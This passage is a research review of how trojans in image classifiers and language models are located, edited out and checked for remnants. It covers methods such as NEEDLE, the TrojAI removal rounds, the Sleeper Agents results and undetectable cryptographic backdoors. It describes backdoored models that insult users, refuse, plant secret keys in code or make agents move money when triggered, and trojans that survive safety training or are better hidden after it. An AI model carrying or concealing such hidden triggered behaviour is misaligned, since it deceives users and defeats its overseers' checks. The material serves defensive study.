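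Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on InterpBench won't be accurate on large language models. This is plausible, but a method could also fail because of a quirk in how the tester built the network. Passing is weak evidence that a method will work on trojans, because a typical InterpBench circuit performs the network's only task, whereas a trojan is a small exception in a network that does much else. Networks with several circuits come closer, but each circuit still does its own task and none overrides another.

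## Editing the part of a network that carries a trojan

A tester studying an ordinary trojaned network has no known circuit to compare a proposed mechanism with, but she can check the proposal by editing that part of the network. If the proposal is right, a small edit there should remove the trojan and change little else, and a small edit to the same part of a clean network should be able to insert a trojan.

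Suppose a colleague reports that 12 neurons in one layer of the animal classifier turn the blue triangle into the answer "horse". The tester disables them, and the ASR falls from 97% to 2% while clean accuracy stays near 94%. Then she disables 12 randomly chosen neurons in a different layer and gets the same result. The first edit is therefore poor evidence for the colleague's explanation. The trigger's signal has to pass through many layers to reach the output, and she may be able to block it at almost any of them.

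Researchers often check a localisation only by editing the suggested component. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) object in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this doesn't show whether the same change was possible elsewhere, or whether the suggested component was the best one to edit. A convincing test must also make edits elsewhere for comparison, and measure damage to the model as well as the attack success rate.

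### Replacing whole modules with one or two directions

Lamparth and Reuel (2023) carried out much of this test in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They began with toy transformers of three layers and 338,000 weights. The training texts were strings of words without grammar, drawn from a positive list, a negative list and, for some models, a neutral list. The models learned to follow a positive word with more positive words. But in 3% of the texts, negative words followed one particular positive word, the trigger. To measure the trojan, they counted how many of the model's ten most likely next words were negative. After a positive word and the trigger, an average of 35% were negative in the two-list model and 23% in the three-list model.

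To find the responsible components, they replaced each module's output with its average over texts without the trigger. Replacing any of the three MLPs this way eliminated the negative words. In the three-list model, replacing the second or third attention layer increased them, and replacing the first made the model's language incoherent. In the two-list model, replacing the third attention layer also lowered the share of negative words, from 35% to 8%. The logit lens indicated that the MLPs mattered most. At the trigger, the first MLP's top ten words were all negative. Another method, which copied in activations from texts without the trigger, disrupted the model too much to be informative.

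They then replaced an entire MLP with a much simpler substitute. They recorded the MLP's outputs on test inputs and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which those outputs varied most. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is one of these directions, with length 1, and *h* is the module's input, the substitute computes

$$f(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i$$

It measures how far *h* points along each direction, multiplies that by a number *σ<sub>i</sub>*, and discards everything else. The two-list model needed one direction and the three-list model needed two, so there were only one or two numbers to adjust.

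With the substitute in place of the first MLP, the two-list model again produced 35% negative words after the trigger. Lamparth and Reuel had chosen *σ* to reproduce scores like this one, so the match is partly a result of that choice. The effects of changing *σ* are better evidence. Multiplying it by 0.8 lowered the share to 20%, by 0.6 lowered it to zero, and by 1.1 raised it to 42%, while the scores for the other word pairs stayed the same. A similar substitute for the second attention layer of the three-list model gave them little control. Large changes to its numbers only moved the share from 23% to between 26% and 30%.

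But the edits had side effects. Replacing the first MLP raised the two-list model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from 5.46 to 6.25. In the three-list model, one setting strengthened the trojan but reduced how often the model continued negative text with negative words, from 100% to 8%.

Lamparth and Reuel repeated the work on GPT-2 Medium, a real language model with 24 layers and 355 million weights, which they had trained to write toxic text after a three-word phrase. Their ASR for this model is the average probability of toxicity according to a classifier, so 0.29 doesn't mean that 29% of outputs were toxic. They edited the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together:

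| Model | Edit | ASR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | None | 0.29 | 3.25 |
| Trojaned | Average output | 0.12 | 3.34 |
| Trojaned | Two-direction substitute, set to restore the trojan | 0.19 | 3.35 |
| Trojaned | Two-direction substitute, set to weaken it | 0.07 | 3.34 |
| Clean | None | 0.00 | 3.35 |
| Clean | Two-direction substitute | 0.03 | 3.44 |
| Clean | Substitute, plus changes to how the model represents the trigger words | 0.06 | 3.44 |

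The substitute restored less than half of what averaging had removed, and the trojan inserted into the clean model was very weak. Other researchers have used model editing to insert much more reliable trojans.

The evidence that the mechanism is in layers 2 and 3 is also mixed. Averaging the output of the layer 6 MLP alone lowered the ASR to 0.13, almost as far as averaging the outputs of the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together. Lamparth and Reuel also kept a single MLP fixed while they fine-tuned the model on the poisoned data. The ASR was 0.14 with the layer 2 MLP fixed and 0.12 with the layer 22 MLP fixed. They point out that fixing a module changes what training can do, so the trojan may end up somewhere else. If so, this kind of training tends to put a trojan in the early MLPs, but other modules can hold one too.

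### Removing a single direction

A smaller edit keeps the module and removes one direction from what it can read. Let *v* be a direction of length 1 along which the activations shift when the trigger is present, and let *W* be the weight matrix that reads them. The edited matrix is

$$W' = W(I-vv^{\top})$$

For any input *x*, *vvᵀx* is the part of *x* that lies along *v*, so *W′* subtracts that part and applies *W* to the rest. It maps *v* to zero and gives the same output as *W* for any input perpendicular to *v*.

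The trouble comes from useful features that are neither parallel nor perpendicular to *v*. In the animal classifier, the trojan's direction might overlap with a feature for manes, since both push the network towards "horse". Say this feature is a direction *u*, also of length 1, whose cosine with *v* is 0.6. Then

$$u = 0.6\,v + 0.8\,w$$

where *w* has length 1 and is perpendicular to *v*. The edit deletes the first term, so the feature keeps 0.8 of its length. It also points in a slightly different direction. A neuron whose weights match *u* exactly would have responded with 1, and now responds with *u* · 0.8*w* = 0.64. The network has lost about a third of this neuron's evidence for manes and might start to miss real horses. In general, for a cosine *c*, the feature keeps √(1 − *c*²) of its length and the neuron keeps 1 − *c*² of its response. With a cosine of 0.1, the neuron would keep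 99%, so small overlaps do little harm.

An engineer can also make the edit on the output side, with (*I* − *vvᵀ*)*W*, which stops a module from writing along *v*. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) made this edit to trojaned image classifiers from BackdoorBench. To find the direction, they ran the same images with and without the trigger and averaged the differences in activations. They then removed it from the first layer and from the output of every attention and MLP layer. Across 33 networks whose trojans worked at least 90% of the time, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Robust accuracy, the share of triggered images classified correctly, rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. Only the Blended attack on a dataset with 100 classes survived.

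These results are very good compared with those of most BackdoorBench defences, but the comparison is unfair because Karayalçin and colleagues used the trigger to find the direction. They say the method is not meant as a defence. The edit is strong evidence that the direction carries the trojan, but it doesn't show which layers compute the direction, because they edited every layer that writes to the residual stream.

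### When the trojan overlaps with refusals

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, applied a similar edit to two chat models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, each with about four billion weights, and encountered the overlap problem. They implanted six trojans in each model, combining two kinds of trigger with three payloads: an insult, a refusal to help, and a secret key inserted into code. They estimated each trojan's direction, *b*, mainly from the difference between average activations with and without the trigger.

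Removing *b* alone worked well against the trojan. For an insult trojan in Gemma, the ASR fell to 5.5%. But the model also gave harmful answers to 14 percentage points more of the dangerous requests in a safety test, because *b* overlapped with the directions that the model uses to refuse them. Their method, NEEDLE, therefore protects refusals explicitly. They compared refusals with harmful answers to find four perpendicular directions associated with refusing, which form the columns of a matrix *R*. The edit is

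$$W' = W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b$$

where *u* is the part of *b* that lies outside the refusal directions. Since *b* · *u* equals ‖*u*‖², the edited module writes nothing along *b*. Since *u* is perpendicular to every column of *R*, what the module writes along the refusal directions doesn't change.

This protection requires a larger change to the weights. If *b* has a cosine of 0.6 with the refusal directions, *u* has a length of 0.8, and the edit has to change the weights 1.25 times as much as plain removal would (1/0.8). With a cosine of 0.95, it would be 3.2 times as much. The extra change goes into unprotected directions.

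Kim and colleagues edited layers 12 to 34 in order. After each one, they made a small correction for shifts in the refusal directions that the earlier edits had caused. They compared NEEDLE with four other methods, averaged over the six trojans:

| Method | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Qwen | Loss of ability, Gemma | Loss of ability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
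| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| The same, with the trigger added to every prompt | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| CROW (discourages abrupt changes between layers) | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX (suppresses suspicious components, then fine-tunes) | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | −3.9% |

The loss of ability is an average over tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, with coding tests for the code trojans. Negative numbers are improvements. NEEDLE also changed the models' predictions on ordinary prompts the least. Only NEEDLE and fine-tuning with the trigger require the engineer to know the trigger.

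The averages overstate NEEDLE's advantage over fine-tuning with the trigger. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 1% or less for all the insult and refusal trojans, often further than NEEDLE did. Fine-tuning's average is about 29% because it failed on the code trojans, where the ASR stayed between 84% and 92%. For these trojans, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on general instructions but used coding prompts to estimate NEEDLE's direction, so fine-tuning on coding prompts might have closed much of the gap.

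NEEDLE has a clearer advantage in limiting side effects. On the refusal trojans, it increased harmful answers by 2 to 9 points, while fine-tuning with the trigger increased them by 12 to 19, probably because it trains the model not to refuse. These trojans were also the hardest for NEEDLE, with an ASR of up to 15.5%. This is expected from the geometry, because the payload is itself a refusal and the edit must remove one kind of refusal while preserving another.

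Kim and colleagues also tested the method on the insult trojan in Gemma with parts of it switched off. When they protected one refusal direction instead of four, harmful answers rose by 11.6 points, compared with 5.8 for the full method. The main overlap was evidently with refusal directions that a simpler analysis would have missed.

Other trojans may share parts of the network with the model's other abilities. Gaperon is a family of English and French language models whose developers trained them to switch languages after a trigger phrase. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that the attention heads that process the trigger overlap with those that normally determine the output language. The shared heads made up between 18% and 43% of all the heads in either group. For two groups of ten heads, that would mean three to six in common. Disabling all the heads that process the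 trigger could therefore impair the model's ordinary French.

### Components that detect the trigger but don't control it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used the Gaperon models to test whether features that recognise a trigger are also good places to edit. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. In layer 15 of the eight-billion-parameter model, they found features in all three places that detected the trigger perfectly, with an F1 of 1.

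Only the residual-stream features gave much control. In one run, removing them lowered the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. In another, the share for the German trigger fell from 92% to zero. Removing features from a French attention autoencoder made no difference, even though one of them detected the trigger with an F1 of 1. Detection scores therefore gave no reason to prefer the features that worked. These are the best results from a large search over settings, but Antoun and colleagues searched all three places in the same way.

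They also tried to induce the behaviour by adding one feature's direction to prompts without a trigger. This produced French in up to 95% of cases in layer 15. It never produced German in more than 1% of cases when they tested the model layer by layer, although removing German features had worked well. The models had seen very little German in training, so a single direction may not have been enough to produce it. Inducing a behaviour requires supplying everything the trigger normally does, while breaking any necessary step can be enough to remove it.

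Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, located trojans in attention heads. They replaced one head's output on a clean prompt with its average output on triggered prompts, and measured how much more likely the payload became. They then disabled the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total. In a second test, they added up those heads' average outputs to make a single vector and subtracted it from the activations at one layer. As a control, they made vectors from randomly chosen heads. The table gives the ASR in each case, at the best layer for the vectors:

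| Model and payload | No edit | 32 heads disabled | Vector subtracted | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, wrong news category | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama 2, refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama 2, harmful answer | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong news category | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful answer | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

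Yu and colleagues write that disabling about 3% of the heads reduces the attack success rate by over 90%, but this was true of only two of the six trojans. Many studies lack a control like the random vectors, which showed that the choice of heads mattered.

A replication on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, found that even the successful edits often failed to restore normal answers. It studied the refusal trojan, for which the ASR counts only one exact sentence. After the vector edit, Llama 2 often refused in slightly different words. The edited model gave a good answer to 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 65.6% of prompts without the trigger, so the edit restored about 46% of normal performance, not the 95% implied by the ASR. For Qwen2.5, it restored 28%, not 75%. Disabling heads also made Qwen2.5's answers to ordinary prompts worse,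 starting at two heads, before the edit had much effect on the trojan.

### Edits that need less knowledge

All of these edits relied on triggered examples except the module replacements, which still needed the trigger to appear somewhere in the data. Other methods require different information.

*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) describes a method that cuts connections between a model's components. They treated GPT-2 Small as a graph with 11,611 connections, gave each a weight between 0 (cut) and 1 (intact), and trained these weights to make the model worse at predicting toxic text without making it worse at predicting ordinary text. A penalty kept the number of cuts small. Nobody had implanted the toxicity, so there was no ground truth to test against, but an engineer could apply the method to a trojan given examples of the trojan being triggered.

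In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) rescaled the weights in the later half of an image classifier. They ran a few images through the network and converted the activations into multipliers for the weights. The multipliers average 1 and are lower where the activations were higher, reaching zero for an activation two standard deviations above average.

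In *If You Don't Understand It, Don't Use It*, Hernandez (2024) inserted an extra layer, called a filter, between two existing layers of GPT-2 Small. Hernandez kept the original weights fixed and trained the filter on clean text, hoping it would pass on what is needed to process ordinary text and block the rest.

| Method | What the engineer needs | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting 12 connections | Examples of the bad behaviour | Average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.33 | Loss on ordinary text rose from 4.26 to 4.28 |
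| Rescaling weights, trigger known | As few as four new images, plus the trigger | ASR fell from 94.5% to 0% on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.5% |
| Rescaling weights, trigger unknown | As few as four new images | ASR fell from 94.5% to 0.3% on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.2% |
| Adding a filter | Clean text | Removed the trojan in roughly 10% of cases, partly in 60%, not at all in 30% | An extra layer to run, and sometimes gibberish |

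After rescaling with a known trigger, the network no longer recognised any image of the target class, though overall accuracy fell by only five points because that class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. This loss is an extreme example of the overlap between a trojan and the features it exploits. Hsieh and colleagues then fine-tuned the network briefly, which restored accuracy on the target class to 42% but also raised the ASR to 9.8%. On another network, when they didn't know the trigger, the same repair raised the ASR from zero to 92%.

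Fine-tuning with the same objective lowered the average toxicity score to 0.009, further than cutting 12 connections did. But it made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed toxic text, with a loss of 7.40 instead of 4.62. Cutting the connections left that loss almost unchanged.

None of the three is a strong test of localisation. Li and colleagues chose the connections because cutting them worked, so the success of the cuts can't confirm an independent explanation. Hernandez expected the filter to delete a direction that represents the trojan. But filters worked better than setting activations to zero, which shouldn't happen if filters only delete information. Hernandez suggests that a filter may also add something that cancels the trojan later in the network.

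### Whether localisation predicts where to edit

The most direct challenge to the whole approach comes from work on facts. Hase and colleagues studied causal tracing, the localisation method behind the ROME editing technique. A model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding noise to its representation of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

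$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

A score near 1 suggests that the scored layers carry the fact. If localisation identifies the best layers to edit, ROME should rewrite a fact most successfully in the layers with the highest scores.

Hase and colleagues tested whether the tracing effect predicts editing success, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits, success had a slightly negative correlation with the tracing effect (−0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. The result held for other editing methods, models and datasets.

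This result may not apply directly to trojans. Hase and colleagues found that ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Tracing also measures what restores an old answer, whereas ROME installs a new one, and a later layer may be able to override a fact without storing it. To address this mismatch, they designed an editing task that closely matched tracing. The tracing effect did predict success on that task, but always editing a fixed early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

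Antoun and colleagues provide a partial counterexample. Earlier circuit analysis of Gaperon had traced the French trigger's signal through the residual stream at the trigger's last word, and they correctly predicted that this would be the best place to edit. But that analysis had followed the signal step by step, which is more informative than a score for each layer, and the result comes from one harmless behaviour in one family of models.

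With NEEDLE, the choice of layers mattered mainly for side effects. When Kim and colleagues edited layers 1 to 22 instead of 12 to 34, the ASR for the insult trojan fell from 3% to zero, but the loss of ability rose from 0.2% to 3.5%. In the LessWrong replication, the vector edit on Llama 2 had a similar tradeoff. Editing layer 20 gave the lowest ASR, but editing layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

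## Checking whether a removed trojan is really gone

Engineers usually judge an edit by the attack success rate (ASR) on the known trigger. Suppose an edit lowers the ASR for a blue triangle from 97% to 2%, close to the clean control's 1%. The network now rarely labels photographs with that triangle "horse", but it may still do so for a larger or paler one, since networks often respond to triggers that were not in their training data. Even if no triangle works, the neurons that detected triangles may remain, and a little further training might reconnect them to "horse".

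A trojan can therefore be gone in three senses, which need different measurements:

| Outcome | Measurement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The known trigger no longer works | ASR on new inputs with that trigger | Other triggers that still work |
| Variants of the trigger no longer work | ASR on altered triggers, compared with a clean control's rate on the same inputs | Variants that nobody tried |
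| The mechanism is absent | Comparison with a clean control's activations, and with how quickly it learns the trojan | Remnants that affect neither comparison |

Variants should also be tested on the control, because a triangle large enough to cover the cow would confuse any network. If a triangle of twice the usual size has an ASR of 40% in the repaired network and 3% in the control, the edit has blocked one trigger and left others working. Some trojans respond to a general rule, such as a writing style, that an unlimited number of inputs can fit. Testing a list of variants can't show that such a trojan is gone because, as Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, an attacker can produce a new trigger for each one the defender blocks.

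### TrojAI's removal rounds

TrojAI began as a detection programme, and its second phase, from 2022, added removal. In a removal round, the test team trained trojaned and clean networks and held out test inputs with and without triggers. It gave each network, sometimes with a little data, to the competing teams' software without revealing whether the network was trojaned. The software returned a repaired network, which could include extra steps for screening inputs, and the test team ran this network on the held-out inputs.

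The main score, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the ASR that the repair removed by the share of accuracy that it preserved:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair lowers the ASR from 98% to 7% and accuracy from 94% to 91%, the two factors are 0.93 and 0.97, and the fidelity is 0.90. For a clean network, the first factor is always 1, so fidelity depends only on accuracy. For language models, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, replaces accuracy.

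Because the formula multiplies the factors, a repair that eliminates the trojan but ruins the network scores low. Lowering the ASR from 98% to zero and accuracy from 94% to 10% gives a fidelity of 0.11, whereas BackdoorBench's DER would be 0.57.

Reese and colleagues divide the approaches into three groups. The first rejects suspicious inputs. A team led by the company Peraton recorded how a network's outputs change after slight disturbances to clean inputs, and rejected any input whose outputs changed unusually. SRI International trained a separate network, PSMA, to compare an input's activations with those of 300 reference images. One version determines whether to reject the input, and another corrects the activations so that the classifier gives the right answer.

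The second group purifies inputs. Many image triggers have sharp edges or fine patterns, so a team at Boston University blurred each image, or filtered out its finest detail, before the network processed it. This should work less well on triggers without fine detail, such as a gradual change of colour across the image.

The third group corrects the model itself, often without first locating the trojan. Selective Amnesia (SEAM), from Peraton and Indiana University, retrains the network on clean images with random labels until it has lost both the trojan and its ordinary task, then retrains it on the ordinary task with a small number of correctly labelled images. A method from the University of California, San Diego, replaces the final layer's weights with a fixed, symmetrical arrangement and fine-tunes the other layers to fit it. SRI's Tele-LoRA, for language models, is trained on other models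 with known trojans. It uses a model's activations on harmless sentences to predict the weights of an adapter that should suppress the trojan.

These are SRI's results in the June 2024 image-classification round, with simple weight pruning for comparison:

| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy, trojaned networks | Clean accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
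| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues also give the last fidelity as 0.94, but either figure is a very good score. However, PSMA doesn't change the classifier's weights, so the trojan is still in the network and works whenever someone runs it without PSMA. Fidelity measures only the first of the three outcomes, so PSMA can score well without removing the trojan. PSMA had also learned from 288 traffic-sign classifiers from an earlier round, half of them trojaned. In a separate test on that earlier collection, taking the reference images from a different dataset raised the ASR from 18% to 29%.

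Language models were much harder to repair. These are four of the seven entries on the leaderboard at the end of 2024:

| Entry | ASR after repair | MMLU | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest fidelity | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Example entry | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest ASR | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

Even the best entry left a trojan that worked two thirds of the time. The entry with the lowest ASR had evidently ruined the models, since their MMLU accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The fidelity scores are also less impressive than they look, because a program that returned every model unchanged would average about 0.43. It would score 1 on the clean models and 0 on the trojaned ones, and the leaderboard's averages imply that about four in seven of the models were trojaned.

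Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. The programme's methods make trojans less effective, but a defender can't rule out that part of a trojan remains after the repair. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on trojan defences in *SoK* and tested 16 defences against five attacks in more than 3,000 experiments. How well a defence worked depended heavily on the evaluation setup, so a low ASR in one setup is weak evidence that the same defence will remove a trojan in another.

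### Comparing a repaired network with a clean control

A tester can look for remnants that the ASR misses by measuring how many examples the repaired network needs to relearn the trojan. She trains copies of the repaired animal classifier and the clean control on photographs of animals other than horses, each with a blue triangle and the label "horse". The control needs 400 of these photographs to reach an ASR of 90%, but the repaired network needs only 20, a ratio of 0.05. The ratio should be about 1 if the repair had made the network like one that never had the trojan.

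Something in the repaired network evidently gives it a head start, but this might not be the trojan, because fine-tuning or pruning could have made the network quicker to learn any new association. The tester can check this by teaching both networks an unrelated trojan, such as a red circle that means "goat". If the repaired network needs 380 photographs to learn the red circle and the control needs 400, a general change in learning speed can't explain the head start on the original trojan. If the repaired network needs only 25, a general change probably does explain it. The tester should also apply the same repair to a copy of the control. She should repeat everything with several random seeds, because two networks trained in the same way can learn at different speeds.

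The network may also still recognise blue triangles but no longer associate them with horses. To check, she can teach it that a blue triangle means "cow". If this also takes about 20 photographs, most of the head start comes from recognising the triangle. If it takes 350, the link to "horse" has probably survived. A leftover triangle detector is less worrying, since a network trained on road signs might have one without any trojan.

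A ratio well above 1 would also be odd, because it would mean the network learns the trojan more slowly than the control does. This can happen if an engineer who knows the trigger fine-tunes the network on triangle photographs with their correct labels, which teaches it to ignore triangles. The slower learning is useful protection, but it doesn't show that the original mechanism is absent, because the network may have learned to override it.

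### What standard defences left behind

Two papers from 2024 found traces of trojans in image classifiers that standard defences had apparently cleaned. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues used BackdoorBench to implant four kinds of trojan and tested five ways of removing them. All five achieved a very low ASR, but the networks regained their trojans after brief retraining, while clean networks given the same retraining kept a low ASR. For two of the best defences, the ASR returned to an average of about 82% in networks repaired with adversarial neuron pruning and about 85% in those repaired with a fine-tuning method called FST.

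Networks that Min and colleagues had fine-tuned on triggered images with correct labels also kept a low attack success rate after retraining. This counts against the idea that any fine-tuning makes a network easier to retrain, although these networks had been taught to ignore the trigger. Min and colleagues think most defences leave the weights too close to those of the trojaned network, so a little training can move them back. They designed a defence that moves the weights further, and networks treated with it were much more resistant to relearning the trojan.

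Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for remnants in the activations. They identified the neurons most affected by the trigger in the trojaned network, then compared how these neurons respond to triggered images in the trojaned, repaired and clean networks. If *S* is the similarity between two networks' activations at one layer, with 1 meaning identical, the layer's score is

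$$\frac{S(\text{repaired},\text{trojaned})-S(\text{clean},\text{trojaned})}{1-S(\text{clean},\text{trojaned})}$$

The score, averaged over all layers, is 0 for the clean network and 1 for the trojaned one. For example, if the repaired network's similarity to the trojaned one is 0.85 and the clean network's is 0.40, the score is (0.85 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.75. Zhu and colleagues found high scores even where the attack success rate was almost zero, and concluded that the trojans were dormant.

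The score alone doesn't show that part of the trojan remains. A repaired network starts from the trojaned network's weights, so even after a perfect repair its activations would probably resemble the trojaned network's more than a separately trained network's would. The repaired network could also recognise the trigger without acting on it. Zhu and colleagues provided stronger evidence by reactivating the dormant trojans, but this kind of test also needs a clean network as a control, because someone who searches hard enough can find inputs that fool any network. Min and colleagues also reactivated trojans, but found that their first method worked on clean networks too, so they had to change it before its success could count as evidence of a remnant.

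### Trojans that survive safety training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* that trojans in language models can survive safety training, which is further training meant to prevent harmful behaviour. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some trojans persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the trojan's behaviour.

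One likely reason is that safety training seldom includes the trigger. A trojaned model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so there is little for the training to correct. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They implanted eight trojans in language models from the Qwen and Llama families, and most of the same trojans in two Gaperon models, which already had trojans that switch the language. As a control, they trained the models on ordinary text without triggers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this did not change the attack success rates, though the training lasted only 20 steps.

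Training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes also suppressed trojans with different triggers. When Bouger and colleagues removed the trojan that made Llama 3.1 8B switch to German, the one that made it switch to French also stopped working. Removing the trojans that changed the text to capitals or lower case also disabled the French one. But two trojans that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", almost always survived the removal of the others. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one trojan tended to disable another when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. They suggest that developers could implant trojans and later remove them, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker had added.

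Huang and colleagues tested a version of this idea on Qwen3-8B, set up as an agent that can use tools to send email or transfer money. The model already had one trojan, which they assumed the defender did not know about, and they implanted a second with a known trigger. Adding the second trojan erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the first trojan persisted, weakened, or was rerouted so that its trigger produced the second trojan's payload.

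The ASR misses rerouting because it counts only the original payload. If a trigger that used to make the agent delete a file now makes it transfer money, the ASR for deleting the file is zero, but the trigger still works. A better standard is the goal Kim and colleagues set for NEEDLE: a repaired model should respond to a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent.

Huang and colleagues then trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. This usually removed what was left of the first trojan too. The first trojan's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when they trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to acknowledge the trigger and decline to act on it. After the second kind of training, all three models they checked still recognised the second trigger every time but no longer carried out its payload, so a trace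 of the trigger does not prove that a trojan still works.

Huang and colleagues also looked for traces of the first trojan in one repaired model, using a tool similar to the logit lens. Words related to the trigger still ranked high in the tool's output for the middle layers. But before the repair, such words had also ranked high on a harmless input without the trigger. The researchers had set up the tool partly with the trojan's own training data, which may have made these words more likely to appear. Running the same analysis on a clean model would help show how much of the trace comes from the trojan.

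### Undetectable trojans

All these comparisons rely on a detectable difference between a trojaned model and a clean one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that finding any difference can take an infeasible amount of time. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that their result covers two kinds of auditor.

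If an auditor can only run a model, an attacker can use digital signatures to build a trojan that the auditor can't detect, whatever the type of model. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trojan responds only to inputs with a valid signature, so the auditor would have to forge one to see the payload. An attacker can also hide a trojan from an auditor who can examine every weight and all the training data, but the proof for this case covers a specific kind of model, called random Fourier features. Both results assume that certain cryptographic problems are too hard to solve efficiently.

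Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the white-box results applied only to networks with one hidden layer. In one of the two constructions, someone without the secret could efficiently find stronger attacks than the trojan provided. Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to a class of deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights. Their trojan lets the trainer change any input substantially while barely changing the network's output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can do this efficiently.

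For one unusual kind of trojan, honest training and trojaned training produce almost the same distribution of networks, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power would have only a small advantage in telling them apart. Honestly trained networks also contain the kind of input pairs this trojan uses, but nobody knows where they are. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the mechanism is absent, because the trojaned network differs mostly in that its trainer knows where the pairs are. This trojan is very different from one in which a blue triangle makes the network answer "horse".

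### Removing a trojan without finding it

An undetectable trojan may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate *x* + *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u* and asks the program for

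$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

The random numbers cancel, so the answer should be the same. For example, to add 20 and 30 with *u* = 7, the user asks for 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, then 27 + 23. Even if the program always gets 20 + 30 wrong, it will probably get these right. The user repeats this with different values of *u* and takes the most common answer, which is very likely to be correct after enough repetitions. The user never finds out which sums the program gets wrong.

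Goldwasser and colleagues prove that related methods can neutralise trojans in machine-learning models, regardless of how the attacker built the trojan. The methods do require the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern, such as a function close to linear or polynomial, or a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that photograph labels or chatbot answers follow such a pattern, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. Some of their methods produce a new model. Others calculate a safe answer for one input at a time without changing the original model, so the trojan remains in the weights, as it does with PSMA.

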